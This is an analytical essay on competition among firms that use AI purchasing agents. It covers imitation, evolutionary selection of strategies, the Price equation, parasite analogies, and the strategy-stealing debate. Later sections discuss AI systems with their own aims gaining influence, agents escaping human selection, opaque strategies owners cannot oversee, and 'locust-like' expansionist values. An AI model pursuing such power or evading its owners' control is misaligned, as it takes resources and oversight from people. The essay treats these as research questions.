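Firms rarely compete over a single discovery. Suppose suppliers see through each new buying method after three periods, just as the rivals finish copying it, and anyone who still uses it goes back to earning 10%. If the first firm has another method ready every time, it earns 20% throughout. Its share reaches 21.0% after ten periods and 60% after thirty, the same as if it had kept one method secret. The rivals copy every method and gain nothing. The first firm's advantage comes from its ability to find the next method, which rivals can't get by copying its previous agent.

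If each new method instead goes to one of the ten firms at random, no firm can expect to stay ahead. After ten rounds of three periods each, a firm will have received one method on average, with a 35% chance of having received none and a 7% chance of three or more. A firm that received three would be 2.2 times as large as one that received none. In contrast, a firm that discovered all ten methods would be almost 14 times as large as each rival.

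*Innovation and imitation* (Benhabib, Brunet and Hager, 2020) studies a related model with many firms on a ladder of productivity. In each period, a fixed fraction of the firms on every rung move up one rung. The rest stay where they are while the top of the ladder rises. Firms stuck on the bottom rung then jump, either by copying a firm above them or by leapfrogging everyone. All firms have the same chance of advancing, so leaders tend to slip back. If that chance is 90% per period, a firm on the top rung has a 35% chance of staying there for ten periods. The model leaves out the effect of a firm's size on its growth, so it describes who has the best methods, not who has the most capital.

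Capital becomes uneven even when success is random, because gains compound. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) describes a model in which everyone starts with the same capital and talent, and success in one year doesn't affect success in the next. Over time, an arbitrarily small fraction of people comes to hold nearly all the wealth. With ten firms and random discoveries, this concentration would be slow. After a hundred rounds, or 300 periods, the typical gap between two firms (one standard deviation) would be a factor of about 3.2.

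Real differences in ability probably last for a while and then fade. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models this for households. 92% of any difference between a household's rate of return and the average carries over to the next year, a figure in line with studies of real households. A household that earns five points more than average this year can expect to earn about two points more in ten years. In the version without government intervention, the richest 1% end up with about 24% of all wealth and the richest tenth with about 53%, even though wage earners keep buying shares and poorer newcomers replace people who die. Firms that use AI agents might keep their advantages for much longer or shorter than households do.

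### How long innovators' profits last

Most evidence from earlier industries concerns firms that were first to sell a new product, which is only roughly like being first to own a better agent. In *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, Boulding and Christen (2003) found that such pioneers, in samples of consumer and industrial businesses, made more profit than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years, and less after that. The pioneers still had an advantage with customers, but their average costs were higher. A combination of patents, a strong market position and customers who learned little over time could keep a pioneer ahead longer.

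Twelve years is much longer than most innovators have a market to themselves. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) studied 46 major product innovations and found that the average time before competitors entered fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986. They attribute the decline largely to easier transfer of knowledge and skills between firms.

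The two studies used different samples, but together they suggest that a pioneer's extra profit can outlast its monopoly by years. In the ten-firm example, the extra profit ends the day the others copy. A real pioneer also has customers who know its name and would find switching a nuisance. Money market funds are easy to imitate, yet Lieberman and Montgomery report that the first fund of a kind had 29.2% of its market on average, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%.

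The example also leaves out the first firm's later disadvantage. If that firm earned 19% and the others earned 20% after copying it, its share would fall from 12.6% back to 10% in about 31 periods.

Averages like these may overstate how well pioneers do, because some databases omit companies that failed before the first successful one. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used historical records of about 500 brands in 50 product categories to avoid this problem. Almost half of the pioneers had failed. Early market leaders did much better, and they had entered on average 13 years after the pioneers. The result depends partly on who counts as a pioneer. Lieberman and Montgomery object that the study treats Xerox as a latecomer to copiers, when it was the first to sell plain-paper ones.

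Another difficulty is that a pioneer may owe its success to the skills that allowed it to be first. Samsung led several generations of computer memory chips in a row, much like the steady discoverer in the ten-firm example. At the start of each generation it had most of the market and little price competition, and it reinvested the high profits in the next. It had needed a great deal of outside money to build those skills. Success with one generation doesn't guarantee success with the next, however. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer with great success, then failed when personal computers arrived.

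### Leads among AI developers

AI developers have much shorter leads. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with private data. A lead may therefore last longer on work that followers can't prepare for.

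*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates what a lead of this length earned OpenAI. In the four months of 2025 when GPT-5 was its flagship model, OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on the computing power to serve its users, which left $2 billion. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At $2 billion every four months, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to cover that.

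The estimate is rough, since the revenue includes OpenAI's other products and the research also informs later models. Still, Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months. Google does its own research, so tighter secrecy at OpenAI might not have extended GPT-5's lead much.

OpenAI rents its models to anyone, so it is more like the firm that licenses its configuration than the one that keeps it secret. The first firm in the example could charge its 5% fee only because it was the only source. If a free equivalent had appeared after period 6, the fees would have stopped and the first firm's share would have stayed at 23.1%.

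AI vendors may be coming under similar pressure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

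The commercial lead has also changed hands. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) puts revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $11.6 billion for Anthropic and $6.7 billion for OpenAI. In August, Chang's *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (2026) reported that OpenAI was gaining ground again in companies' AI spending. No company seems to hold the lead steadily, but some have a better chance of taking it than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A follower with far less computing power can still distil a finished model, but it can run fewer of the experiments that might produce the next one.

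## When does selection act on strategies rather than on owners?

When nine rivals copy the first appliance maker's buying agent after three periods, the new configuration ends up managing all the industry's capital, while the first firm's share stops at 12.6%. The rivals copied the agent because its owner was visibly doing well, so the owner's success helped decide what spread. This makes it hard to separate selection on configurations from selection on firms. Economists met the same difficulty decades before AI agents existed, when they began to apply Darwin's ideas to firms.

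### Routines as the genes of firms

In the best-known account, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described routines as the genes of firms. A routine is a way of working that a group has learned and can repeat, such as approving an invoice or switching a production line from kettles to toasters. When firms compete, the more profitable ones expand and their routines become more common.

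Hodgson and Knudsen try to make this idea more precise by treating a routine as a capacity rather than as behaviour. A firm that closes at weekends still has its routines on Sunday, and the right cues restart them on Monday. An agent's configuration likewise exists even when the agent is not running.

They also need a test for whether one routine is a copy of another, which they take from Robert Aunger's work on memes. The source must help to cause the copy, the two must be alike in relevant respects, the information that makes them alike must come from the source, and there must now be two things where there was one. A duplicated file clearly passes. A distilled model also passes if it behaves enough like its teacher. Two firms that discover late-quarter buying independently don't pass, because neither caused the other's discovery. If ten firms rent the same model and it recommends late-quarter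 buying to all of them, they have copies of something the vendor made, and none of them has copied a rival. Someone who sees only the firms' orders can't tell which of these things happened.

Their case for treating the firm as the interactor depends on what happens to its routines when it fails. They ask four things of an interactor:

- If it disappears, its routines almost certainly disappear too.
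- The routines are part of it and deal with the outside world through it.
- Other replicators and interactors would almost certainly survive its loss, and it would survive theirs.
- Its own properties affect how many successors its routines can expect.

A production routine is part of the firm in this sense because it consists of many people's interlocking habits, and those people scatter when the firm closes. Employees take their personal skills with them to the next job, so those skills are not part of the firm.

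The parts of an AI agent's configuration differ a lot on the first requirement.

| Part of the configuration | What happens if the firm closes |
|---|---|
| Model rented from a vendor | The vendor goes on renting it to others |
| Skill file from a shared library | Other firms go on using it |
| Secret instructions | They disappear, unless a former employee or a liquidator passes them on |
| Notes on suppliers | They disappear, or somebody buys them and they soon go out of date |
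| Fit with the firm's warehouse and staff | It disappears |

By this test, a rented model is more like an employee's skills than like a routine. Such a model may also violate the requirement that the firm and things outside it can survive without each other. If an appliance maker couldn't stay in business without one vendor's model, its survival would depend on something that isn't part of it. Hodgson and Knudsen's test would then not clearly show where the interactor ends.

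Mergers are another awkward case, because a team can survive inside the company that takes over its firm. Hodgson and Knudsen think this is fairly rare, since research suggests that acquirers have great trouble integrating the firms they buy, and do better when they break up a small firm and replace its culture. An AI purchasing agent should survive more easily than a human team, because the new owner can run the same files the day after the sale and doesn't have to persuade employees to stay. But the agent may not work as well if the new owner closes the warehouse that allowed it to wait for the end of the quarter.

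### How closely a strategy depends on its owner

In Hodgson and Knudsen's account, too, the routines of profitable firms spread as those firms grow and as rivals copy the routines. Copying complicates the requirement that routines disappear along with their firm. If a rival has copied the leader's production routine and the leader goes bankrupt, the leader's version disappears but the routine survives at the rival.

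A strategy's survival depends much less on its original owner's once a few other firms have copied it. If every firm in an industry has a 5% chance of failing each year, independently of the others, a strategy that only one firm uses has a 5% chance of disappearing with its owner that year. With two users, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.25%, and with three it is about 0.01%. The real chances may be higher, since firms with the same strategy may well fail for the same reason. Even so, the survival of a widely copied strategy depends very little on any particular owner.

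Copying also affects which of the winner's other traits become common. Hodgson and Knudsen use the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* objects and selection *for* properties. Suppose the leading appliance maker has an excellent buying agent, a blue logo and an unusual pension scheme. If it takes over the market by growing, there is selection *of* firms with blue logos, but selection *for* the way they buy. The logo and the pension scheme become common along with the agent, though they contributed nothing to the firm's profits. If rivals copy the agent instead, they don't have to copy the logo or the pension scheme.

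This separation works only as well as rivals can judge which choices produced the profit. Copying from behaviour adds a risk because, as Hodgson and Knudsen point out, a person who copies someone else's habit can also pick up features of the performance that were never part of the habit.

A strategy can be tied tightly or loosely to its owner, so it seems better to ask how far selection acts on each than to pick one. Boudry and Friederich take this approach to evolution in general in *The Selfish Machine?*. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which a population can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most typical Darwinian populations, offspring inherit their characteristics from a few parents, copies are accurate but not perfect, and change comes in small steps. But when companies borrow ideas from competitors, lines of descent become tangled,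 and natural selection "loses traction" as an explanation.

They also class growth without clear reproduction as a marginal case, with empires and human societies as examples. A firm that only gets bigger is also a marginal case. So neither the future in which one appliance maker takes over nor the one in which all ten share its methods is a textbook case of natural selection.

The objection about tangled branches is strongest when applied to a family tree of firms. Ten firms that borrow from each other have no clear lines of descent, but if they borrow a single file, the file's family tree may be very tidy. It becomes tangled only when the firms start to mix what they borrow, for instance by combining one rival's instructions with another's tools. So when firms borrow from each other, selection can describe the configurations well even though it describes the owners poorly.

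### The Price equation

A more exact way to compare growth with copying is an equation that George Price published in 1970. It divides the change in any population's average into two parts:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the characteristic of interest. For the appliance makers, *z* is 1 if a firm uses the new configuration and 0 if it doesn't. When all firms start with equal capital, the average of *z* is the share of capital that the configuration manages.

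A firm's growth factor is *w*, so a firm that turns 100 units of capital into 120 has a *w* of 1.2. The average growth factor is *w̄*. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of *w* × *z* minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. It is positive if firms with the new configuration grow faster than the rest. Dividing it by *w̄* gives the *selection term*, the change that would happen if every firm kept its initial configuration.

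Δ*z* is the change within a firm during the period, which is 1 if the firm switches to the new configuration and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average over all firms. Each firm's change counts in proportion to its growth, because a firm that has grown brings more capital with it when it switches. Dividing by *w̄* again gives the *transmission term*.

Enlarging the industry to a hundred equal firms gives whole numbers. Ten use the new configuration and earn 20% in a period, and the other ninety earn 10%. Eighteen of the ninety, a fifth, switch to the new configuration after earning their 10%.

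- The average growth factor is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.11.
- The covariance is 0.1 × 1.2 − 1.11 × 0.1 = 0.009. Divided by 1.11, that is 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points.
- The switching firms contribute 0.18 × 1.1 × 1 = 0.198. Divided by 1.11, that is 0.178, or 17.8 percentage points.

The configuration's share of capital therefore rises from 10% to 28.6%. Its owners' faster growth accounts for 0.8 percentage points of the increase, and copying accounts for 17.8.

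Copying can be much rarer than this and still outweigh growth. With these returns, it does so once one in 110 of the other firms switches per period. This threshold rises as the configuration spreads, reaching about one in 22 when half the capital uses it. It also rises with the difference in returns, but ten percentage points is already a large difference for a single improvement in purchasing. Firms that can get the better agent by changing a subscription will probably switch faster than one in 110 per period.

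This result is less decisive in favour of strategies than it looks, because the same events give a different split if configurations, instead of firms, are the members of the population. The population then has two members. The new configuration manages 1,000 units at the start and 3,180 at the end, so its growth factor is 3.18. The old one goes from 9,000 units to 7,920, a factor of 0.88. Neither configuration turns into the other, so Δ*z* is zero for both, and so is the transmission term. The covariance is now 0.1 × 3.18 − 1.11 × 0.1 = 0.207, and dividing by 1.11 gives the whole 18.6 points.

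| Members of the population | Selection term | Transmission term | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 0.8 points | 17.8 points | 18.6 points |
| Configurations | 18.6 points | 0 | 18.6 points |

Both rows describe the same industry. The eighteen switches count as changes inside firms if firms are the real units, and as reproduction if configurations are. The equation is correct either way, so we can't use it to decide which units are real.

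Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, regards this neutrality as an advantage, because an equation made of covariances assumes nothing about causes. Harré applies a two-level version to firms with AI agents, in which one part measures selection between groups and the other selection among the members of each group. This version suits a company whose plants try different agents and gradually move work to the best one. It is less suited to copying between firms. If all of a firm's agents are alike, selection has no differences to act on inside the firm, so the two-level version has no place for a better configuration that arrives from a competitor. Adding a transmission term would fix that but would also bring back the choice between the two rows of the table.

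The dispute is about causes, which we can identify by changing one factor at a time. The configuration's share after one period would be 10.8% if a court order stopped all copying, and 28% if copying went ahead but a tax evened out the firms' growth. So blocking the copying prevents nearly all of the spread, while evening out growth prevents very little.

The difference in returns could still be essential to the configuration's spread. The eighteen firms may have switched only because they saw ten competitors earning twice as much. In that case the extra profit mattered more as evidence than as money, and a tax that hid it from the eighteen would also have stopped the copying. Or they may have switched because their software vendor withdrew the old version. The same number of firms would then have switched, but not because of the configuration's results.

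Under Hodgson and Knudsen's definition, selection requires that what becomes common depends on how things with certain properties fare in their environment. Copying that responds to a strategy's results therefore counts as selection on strategies, but a forced update does not, however many firms it reaches. Selection acts on strategies more than on owners when most of the spread comes from copying and the copying depends on how well the strategy performs or seems to perform.

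### Owners as hosts

A configuration can seem to perform well without making its owner richer. Hodgson and Knudsen mention "vicarious selection", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, for cases in which managers choose between routines by their own impression of which is more efficient, before market results are known. A configuration that spreads this way has to impress managers. It helps if it also makes money for the firms that adopt it, but they only learn later whether it does.

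Biologists have studied a similar separation in parasites, which can pass from a host to its offspring (vertical transmission) or between unrelated hosts (horizontal transmission). If a parasite can spread only vertically, its numbers depend on how many offspring the host has. Milder strains should then become more common, because a strain that makes its host ill enough to die young or stop breeding also limits its own spread. If the parasite can also spread horizontally, a strain that multiplies fast may infect many unrelated hosts before its first host dies, so harming that host limits its spread less. *Narrow Bottlenecks Affect Pea Seedborne Mosaic Virus Populations during Vertical Seed Transmission* adds another reason why vertical transmission should favour milder strains. Very few virus particles get through a seed into the next plant, so fewer variants compete inside each host, and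 such competition tends to favour harmful ones.

Bull, Molineux and Rice tested the main idea in *Selection of Benevolence in a Host-Parasite System* (1991). They used f1, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli* without killing it. Infected cells grow more slowly, but they still divide, pass the virus to their daughter cells and release new virus particles. The researchers grew milder and more harmful variants of the virus together. When they prevented the virus from infecting other cells, so that it could increase only as its hosts divided, the milder variants took over, but the more harmful variants did better when the virus could spread to other cells.

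For AI agents, an owner's growth corresponds to vertical transmission, and copying between owners corresponds to horizontal transmission. A configuration that spreads only through its owner's growth must help that owner grow in order to spread, while one that spreads by copying can become common even if it makes its adopters slightly poorer.

A hypothetical buying agent obeys its owner's request for low costs by choosing cheaper motors. The savings appear in the first quarterly report, but the warranty claims arrive much later. After paying those claims, a firm using the agent earns a return of 8% instead of the usual 10%. Firms with a tenth of the industry's capital use the agent, and a fifth of the other firms copy it because of the early figures. With firms as the members, the Price equation shows the agent's share of capital losing 0.2 percentage points through growth and gaining 18.0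 through copying. The share rises to 27.9%, although every firm that uses the agent would be better off without it.

The biological evidence is more mixed than the f1 experiment alone suggests. *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* supports the f1 result, since passing cucumber mosaic virus from parent to seed in the small plant *Arabidopsis* made the virus less harmful. But Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, got a different result with M13, a close relative of f1. In their growth conditions, infected bacteria initially multiplied faster than uninfected ones, so the virus started out beneficial. They then varied how much it could spread between hosts. More spread did not favour more harmful viruses, although theory suggested it would. Horizontal transmission removes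 one limit on harm, but harm doesn't necessarily increase as a result. Much the same should be true of copied agents, many of which will be good for everyone who copies them.

Hosts can also change the outcome by defending themselves. The plants in the *Arabidopsis* experiment became more resistant to the virus. *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations* (Shillcock, Úbeda and Wild, 2023) models a host and a parasite that adapt to each other. The host can recover faster, but then it reproduces less. The parasite can spread faster between hosts, but only by killing more of them. When all offspring inherit the infection, the two sometimes evolve milder behaviour. In other cases, both the recovery rate and the death rate end up higher than they would without vertical transmission. If infections end quickly, a parasite has little time to spread, so strains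 that exploit the host faster do better.

An owner that drops any agent after one disappointing quarter could have a similar effect. The owner gets rid of bad agents quickly but also favours those that show results within a quarter, which is how the agent with the cheap motors gets adopted.

The stage of adoption probably matters too. In *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics*, harmful viruses had an advantage early on, while uninfected hosts were plentiful. As those hosts ran short, spreading fast helped the viruses less, but killing hosts still hurt them. By analogy, configurations with impressive early figures and large delayed costs should do best while most firms haven't tried them. Once nearly every firm has adopted a configuration, few are left to win over, and those that chose badly have begun to shrink.

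The comparison has an important limit, because hosts don't choose their parasites. An appliance maker can run the old agent in one plant and the new one in another, compare warranty claims after a year, and then choose between them. It can keep a copy of the old configuration in case it wants to go back. It can also remove the instruction to prefer cheaper motors and keep the rest, which a bacterium can't do with a virus.

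In practice, former users would also warn other managers about the warranty claims. If half the users of the 8% agent gave it up each period, it would still settle at a little over a quarter of the industry's capital, but only if a fifth of the non-users kept trying it every period despite the warnings. So the parasite comparison is most useful where owners have trouble measuring what an agent does for them, because its costs come late, fall in another department or look like bad luck.

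### Breeding or natural selection

A 2026 dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was largely about how much protection such choosing gives. In April, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published an article on "evolvable AI". Their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. The three researchers expect cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystem scenarios.

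Owners who choose between obedient agents look like breeders. But an article that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* questions whether that label still fits when there are many owners and nobody is in charge of them all. The article argues that openly available models and agent templates are cheap to copy and modify, and that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions succeed. "This looks less like husbandry and more like ecology," it says. It adds that selection continues after a developer has finished with a model. A company may select for docility, and a platform that uses the company's model may then select for whatever holds people's attention.

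Boudry, a philosopher, replies that selection by many separate breeders is still breeding. Thousands of people domesticated medieval crops and dogs without a central programme, making their own decisions and often not thinking of themselves as breeders. A platform that selects for attention may do harm, but the harm comes from what its managers want, as it did with cigarettes. Boudry also thinks that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that AI systems will all evolve toward one type, just as dogs became both poodles and huskies.

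The reply is convincing about what to call the process, but its point about variety is weaker when the breeders are competitors. Dog owners wanted different things from their dogs, such as herding, hunting or company. Ten appliance makers all want cheap steel and motors, and they judge a buying agent by almost the same figures, so they could easily all choose the same agent without coordinating.

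The article also argues that domestication gave people an advantage they won't have with AI. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, explains that farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect the farmers' ability to control the animals' reproduction. Developers will breed AI systems for greater cognitive ability, which may make them harder to control. Boudry's counterexample is chess computers, which people have improved for decades without making them any harder to control. But a chess program can only make moves in a game, while a buying agent deals with suppliers and signs contracts.

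The part of the exchange about testing is the most relevant to owners who copy one another. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts in *What Does AI Want?* that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that breeders have always worked this way. Until recently, they chose dogs by what they could see and knew nothing about the genes.

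A dog breeder's mistake, though, usually affected one litter or line, while every copy of a software agent has the same fault from the start. Suppose an agent makes a ruinous mistake in one negotiation out of 10,000. A firm that tests it in 1,000 simulated negotiations has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the mistake. If ten firms each run their own 1,000 tests, the chance that at least one of them sees it is about 63%. But that firm competes with the other nine and may drop the agent without telling them. And if the other nine skip their own tests because the leader has already tested the agent, the chance that any firm sees the mistake in testing falls back to about 9.5%.

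According to the HUN-REN release, the article argues that the reproduction of AI systems should stay under absolute and complete central human control. Competing owners who copy from each other don't have central control, however carefully each of them chooses. Boudry supports a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves without human supervision, but thinks present methods are not close to producing a dangerous kind of evolution. The disagreement is about agents that escape human selection, and obedient agents that move between owners because the owners decide so haven't escaped it.

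The line is harder to draw when owners stop making those decisions one at a time. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter in the same journal, call the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. An appliance maker might tell its agent to install whichever purchasing skill has the best published results each week. The owner still sets the criterion, and the agent follows it. But no one at the firm reviews the skill before the agent uses it to place orders, and if the other nine firms have given the same instruction, the whole industry could be using a new skill to buy steel within a week.

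## Do owners keep their own aims when they copy each other's methods?

Suppose a charitable foundation owns one of the ten appliance makers and spends its profits on hospitals, while a family owns another and spends its profits on yachts. Both firms copy the same buying agent, and it cuts their costs by the same amount. The foundation can now build more hospitals and the family can buy more yachts, and neither owner has had to change its aims.

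If most useful methods are like this one, copying protects the variety of owners' aims. If only the family had the best agent, it might capture most of the industry's profits and spend them on yachts.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano named and examined the premise behind this hope. His concern was AI systems with aims of their own. The assumption is that whatever method such systems use to gain influence, a group of people with the same resources can use an equivalent method and gain about as much. If the AI systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%, people could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI systems. Each group should do as well as the AI systems, so people should end up with about 99% of the influence on average.

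The influence has to be flexible, meaning its holders can decide later what to use it for. Money is a good example. An agent that makes money for the family can make money for the foundation in the same way, with the profits going into a different bank account.

The argument also applies when every AI agent obeys its owner and the owners have different aims. "Stealing" a strategy is a game theory term for doing what the opponent could have done, and it doesn't require theft or even observation. An appliance maker that works out for itself that it should buy late in the quarter has still stolen the strategy.

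### Why symmetry should preserve each group's share

Christiano relies on Jessica Taylor's proof in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* (2017). In these games, players compete for a fixed total, set to 1. Each player's payoff depends on everyone's actions and perhaps on a fact about the world that nobody knows. The games are also symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they swap payoffs.

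Taylor proves that a group making up at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* if it knows the other players' policy. This holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. For Christiano's 99%, *k* is 100.

With ten appliance makers, *k* is 10 if nine of them compete against the family's firm. Each of the nine independently adopts the family's method. All ten now act the same way and their shares add up to 1, so by symmetry each firm expects a tenth and the nine together expect 90%. If the opponent were a group of two firms, the other eight would form four pairs, and each pair would copy the opposing pair's joint plan.

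The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. Six firms out of ten are more than half but less than two thirds, so the theorem guarantees them only half. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no better guarantee is possible, because in some games a group just short of two thirds can't get more than half.

Minorities have no such protection. Suppose there are 100 possible types of plug, and the firms whose appliances use the most common type split all sales equally. Six of ten firms secretly agree on a type chosen at random, and each of the other four has a 1% chance of guessing it. The six can then expect more than 99% of the sales, although the rules are the same for everyone. Taylor uses a game of this kind to show that a majority can sometimes take nearly everything.

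The argument holds better for aims that many owners share. Christiano notes that some strategies, such as preferring to do business with people who have the same values, depend on how many people share those values. A majority can copy such a strategy from a minority, but not the other way around. If nine owners like yachts and buy from each other's friends, the foundation has nobody comparable to buy from.

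Real competitors are rarely symmetric either. Taylor acknowledges that a method that works for one player may depend on that player's circumstances. Copying must therefore mean adopting a general method for planning from one's own circumstances, and it isn't obvious how to infer such a method from another player's actions. A firm with no warehouse, for example, would have to work out what the leader would do without one.

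### Where the owner's aims affect the result

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may be unable to build AI that does what they want. That can't happen if the agents are obedient, but several of the other failures can.

Some aims are easier to pursue because progress towards them is easy to measure. Christiano makes this point about institutions, which may work better when they pursue short-term figures. An agent that works for higher sales can check its results every evening, while one that works for better public health may wait twenty years. The foundation can avoid much of this difficulty by having its agent earn money first and pursuing health when it spends the money. The difficulty remains if the foundation wants the business itself to be good for people's health, for instance by keeping certain chemicals out of its kettles.

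Owners with simple aims may also find it easier to join forces. Two owners who care only about money can merge their firms and divide the profits. If one owner wants hospitals and the other wants to keep a town's factory open, they have more to negotiate. Christiano thinks people have fairly good solutions to this problem. They can pool their resources and divide what they earn, vote on certain uses, or hold a lottery for control of the whole pool.

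Rivals can also try to change the owner's aims instead of influencing the agent. If a rival persuades the foundation's trustees that hospitals are a waste of money, the trustees will redirect their agent themselves. Some aims may be easier to argue for than others, and an owner whose aims are hard to explain can't copy a strategy of persuading people. Owners could reduce this danger by refusing to talk to outsiders, but Christiano expects many people to find that too great a sacrifice.

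The symmetry argument also requires a fixed total, but competitors can often destroy part of what they are competing for. Suppose the foundation and the family each earn 50 units from a shared market. The family demands 70 and threatens a price war that would leave both with nothing. The threat is believable because the family can live without the income. The foundation could make the same threat, but the family knows that the foundation's patients depend on the money. If the foundation believes the family's threat, accepting 30 is better than getting nothing. Both have the same agent and the same information, but the family's aims make it a stronger negotiator. Christiano gives an extreme version in which agents with 1% of the resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half, and says the problem could be a big deal.

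Tolerance of risk can have a similar effect. Suppose a configuration earns 30% per period instead of 20%, but has a 5% chance each period of bankrupting its owner. If five of the ten firms adopt it, on average fewer than two of them will still be in business after twenty periods, but each survivor will be nearly five times as large as a firm that stayed with 20%. The cautious owners could have copied the configuration at any time, but only by accepting a risk they had good reason to avoid. Christiano discusses recklessness in terms of risks to the whole world, and doesn't rate it among the most serious failures.

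The post still concludes that the assumption, though not really true, is a good enough approximation to act on. Of the 23 readers who recorded a probability on Christiano's post that this was right, half put it at 28% or lower, and the answers ranged from 5% to 75%. These readers chose to answer, so they are not a representative sample.

### Strategies that the owner can't understand

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a further objection in the comments on Christiano's post. An AI system with its own aims might develop a long-term strategy too subtle for people to notice or understand. A person whose agent only follows instructions that the person can think of would never tell it to do the same thing.

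Christiano replied that the agent could use the same procedure that the rival used to find its strategy, so it wouldn't need to observe the strategy itself. The owner would do better to tell the agent to make money and keep the owner in control of the company and its profits than to tell it to "start a car company". The agent can then find the subtle strategy for itself.

Dai answered with a comparison to chess. Someone playing a far stronger AI may realise that it is getting better positions, but can only respond by handing every decision to another AI that plays to win. Telling that AI to "get better positions" doesn't help if the person can't judge which positions are better.

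Christiano's reply is adequate for an owner who is willing to hand over decisions. If the foundation tells its agent to earn as much as possible within the law, a strategy the trustees don't understand can still bring in money for hospitals. The reply is less helpful to trustees who want to approve each large decision and know why it is right, because they can match the family's results only by giving up that control and understanding.

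Dai also worried that an owner might use up things it later finds it wants. If the foundation copies a rival's cheap way of disposing of waste, it can put the savings towards a hospital, but it may not be able to buy back a clean river. Dai noted that Christiano meant strategy-stealing to be temporary, lasting only until people had worked out what they wanted and ending before they used most of the universe's resources. That limits the problem on a cosmic scale, but the foundation could still ruin the river within a year.

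### When the aim itself is an advantage

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, asks whether good values can survive long competition even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want. Carlsmith separates labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a security guard, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what the parents care about. People could therefore lose every job to machines while their values still direct the machines' work. This could last only if those values did not put the people who hold them at a disadvantage.

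On the hopeful view, someone who wants to make people happy and someone who wants to make paperclips both need the same things, such as energy, materials and protection from rivals, until the very end. They can therefore use the same methods until one of them starts making paperclips.

Carlsmith's counterexample is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The paperclip maker wouldn't copy this, because it can't make paperclips from a burnt galaxy. Similarly, a founder who wanted only to open new factories could wear out every existing one to pay for the next, but owners who wanted income from their factories wouldn't copy that.

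This differs from an ordinary arms race, in which all sides would prefer smaller arsenals and would all gain from an enforceable agreement. An agent that likes burning galaxies has nothing to gain from agreeing to stop, so others would have to prevent such agents from arising or becoming powerful, for instance by banning them or limiting growth. Carlsmith finds these remedies frightening too, because whoever had enough power to enforce them could become a tyrant or halt progress.

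The example is extreme. Carlsmith concedes that it is "a little cheat-sy" to search through all possible aims for one that beats yours, because real competition may never produce it. Few people want expansion for its own sake. But Carlsmith also describes a milder process, in which someone who values growth as a means gains an advantage by starting to value it as an end. The foundation might postpone its hospitals year after year to build up the business, until its trustees saw the business itself as the goal.

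Another objection is that defence may be easier than attack. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks it about 80% likely that in space, whoever reaches resources first can protect them with fairly little effort. Locust-like rivals could then expand elsewhere but couldn't take what others already held. On that estimate, leaving them alone would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is wary of people's confidence about the nature of space warfare, and the 80% is only the commenter's judgement.

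Easy defence also helps only those who already have something to defend. The same commenter warns of a race to launch space probes in which people who stop to think would lose out. In the appliance industry, the foundation may keep its present customers easily through long contracts and a good name. But if a new market opens, the founder who never stops to think about consequences may sign up most of the customers first, and will then find them easy to keep.

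### Why some scruples may pay

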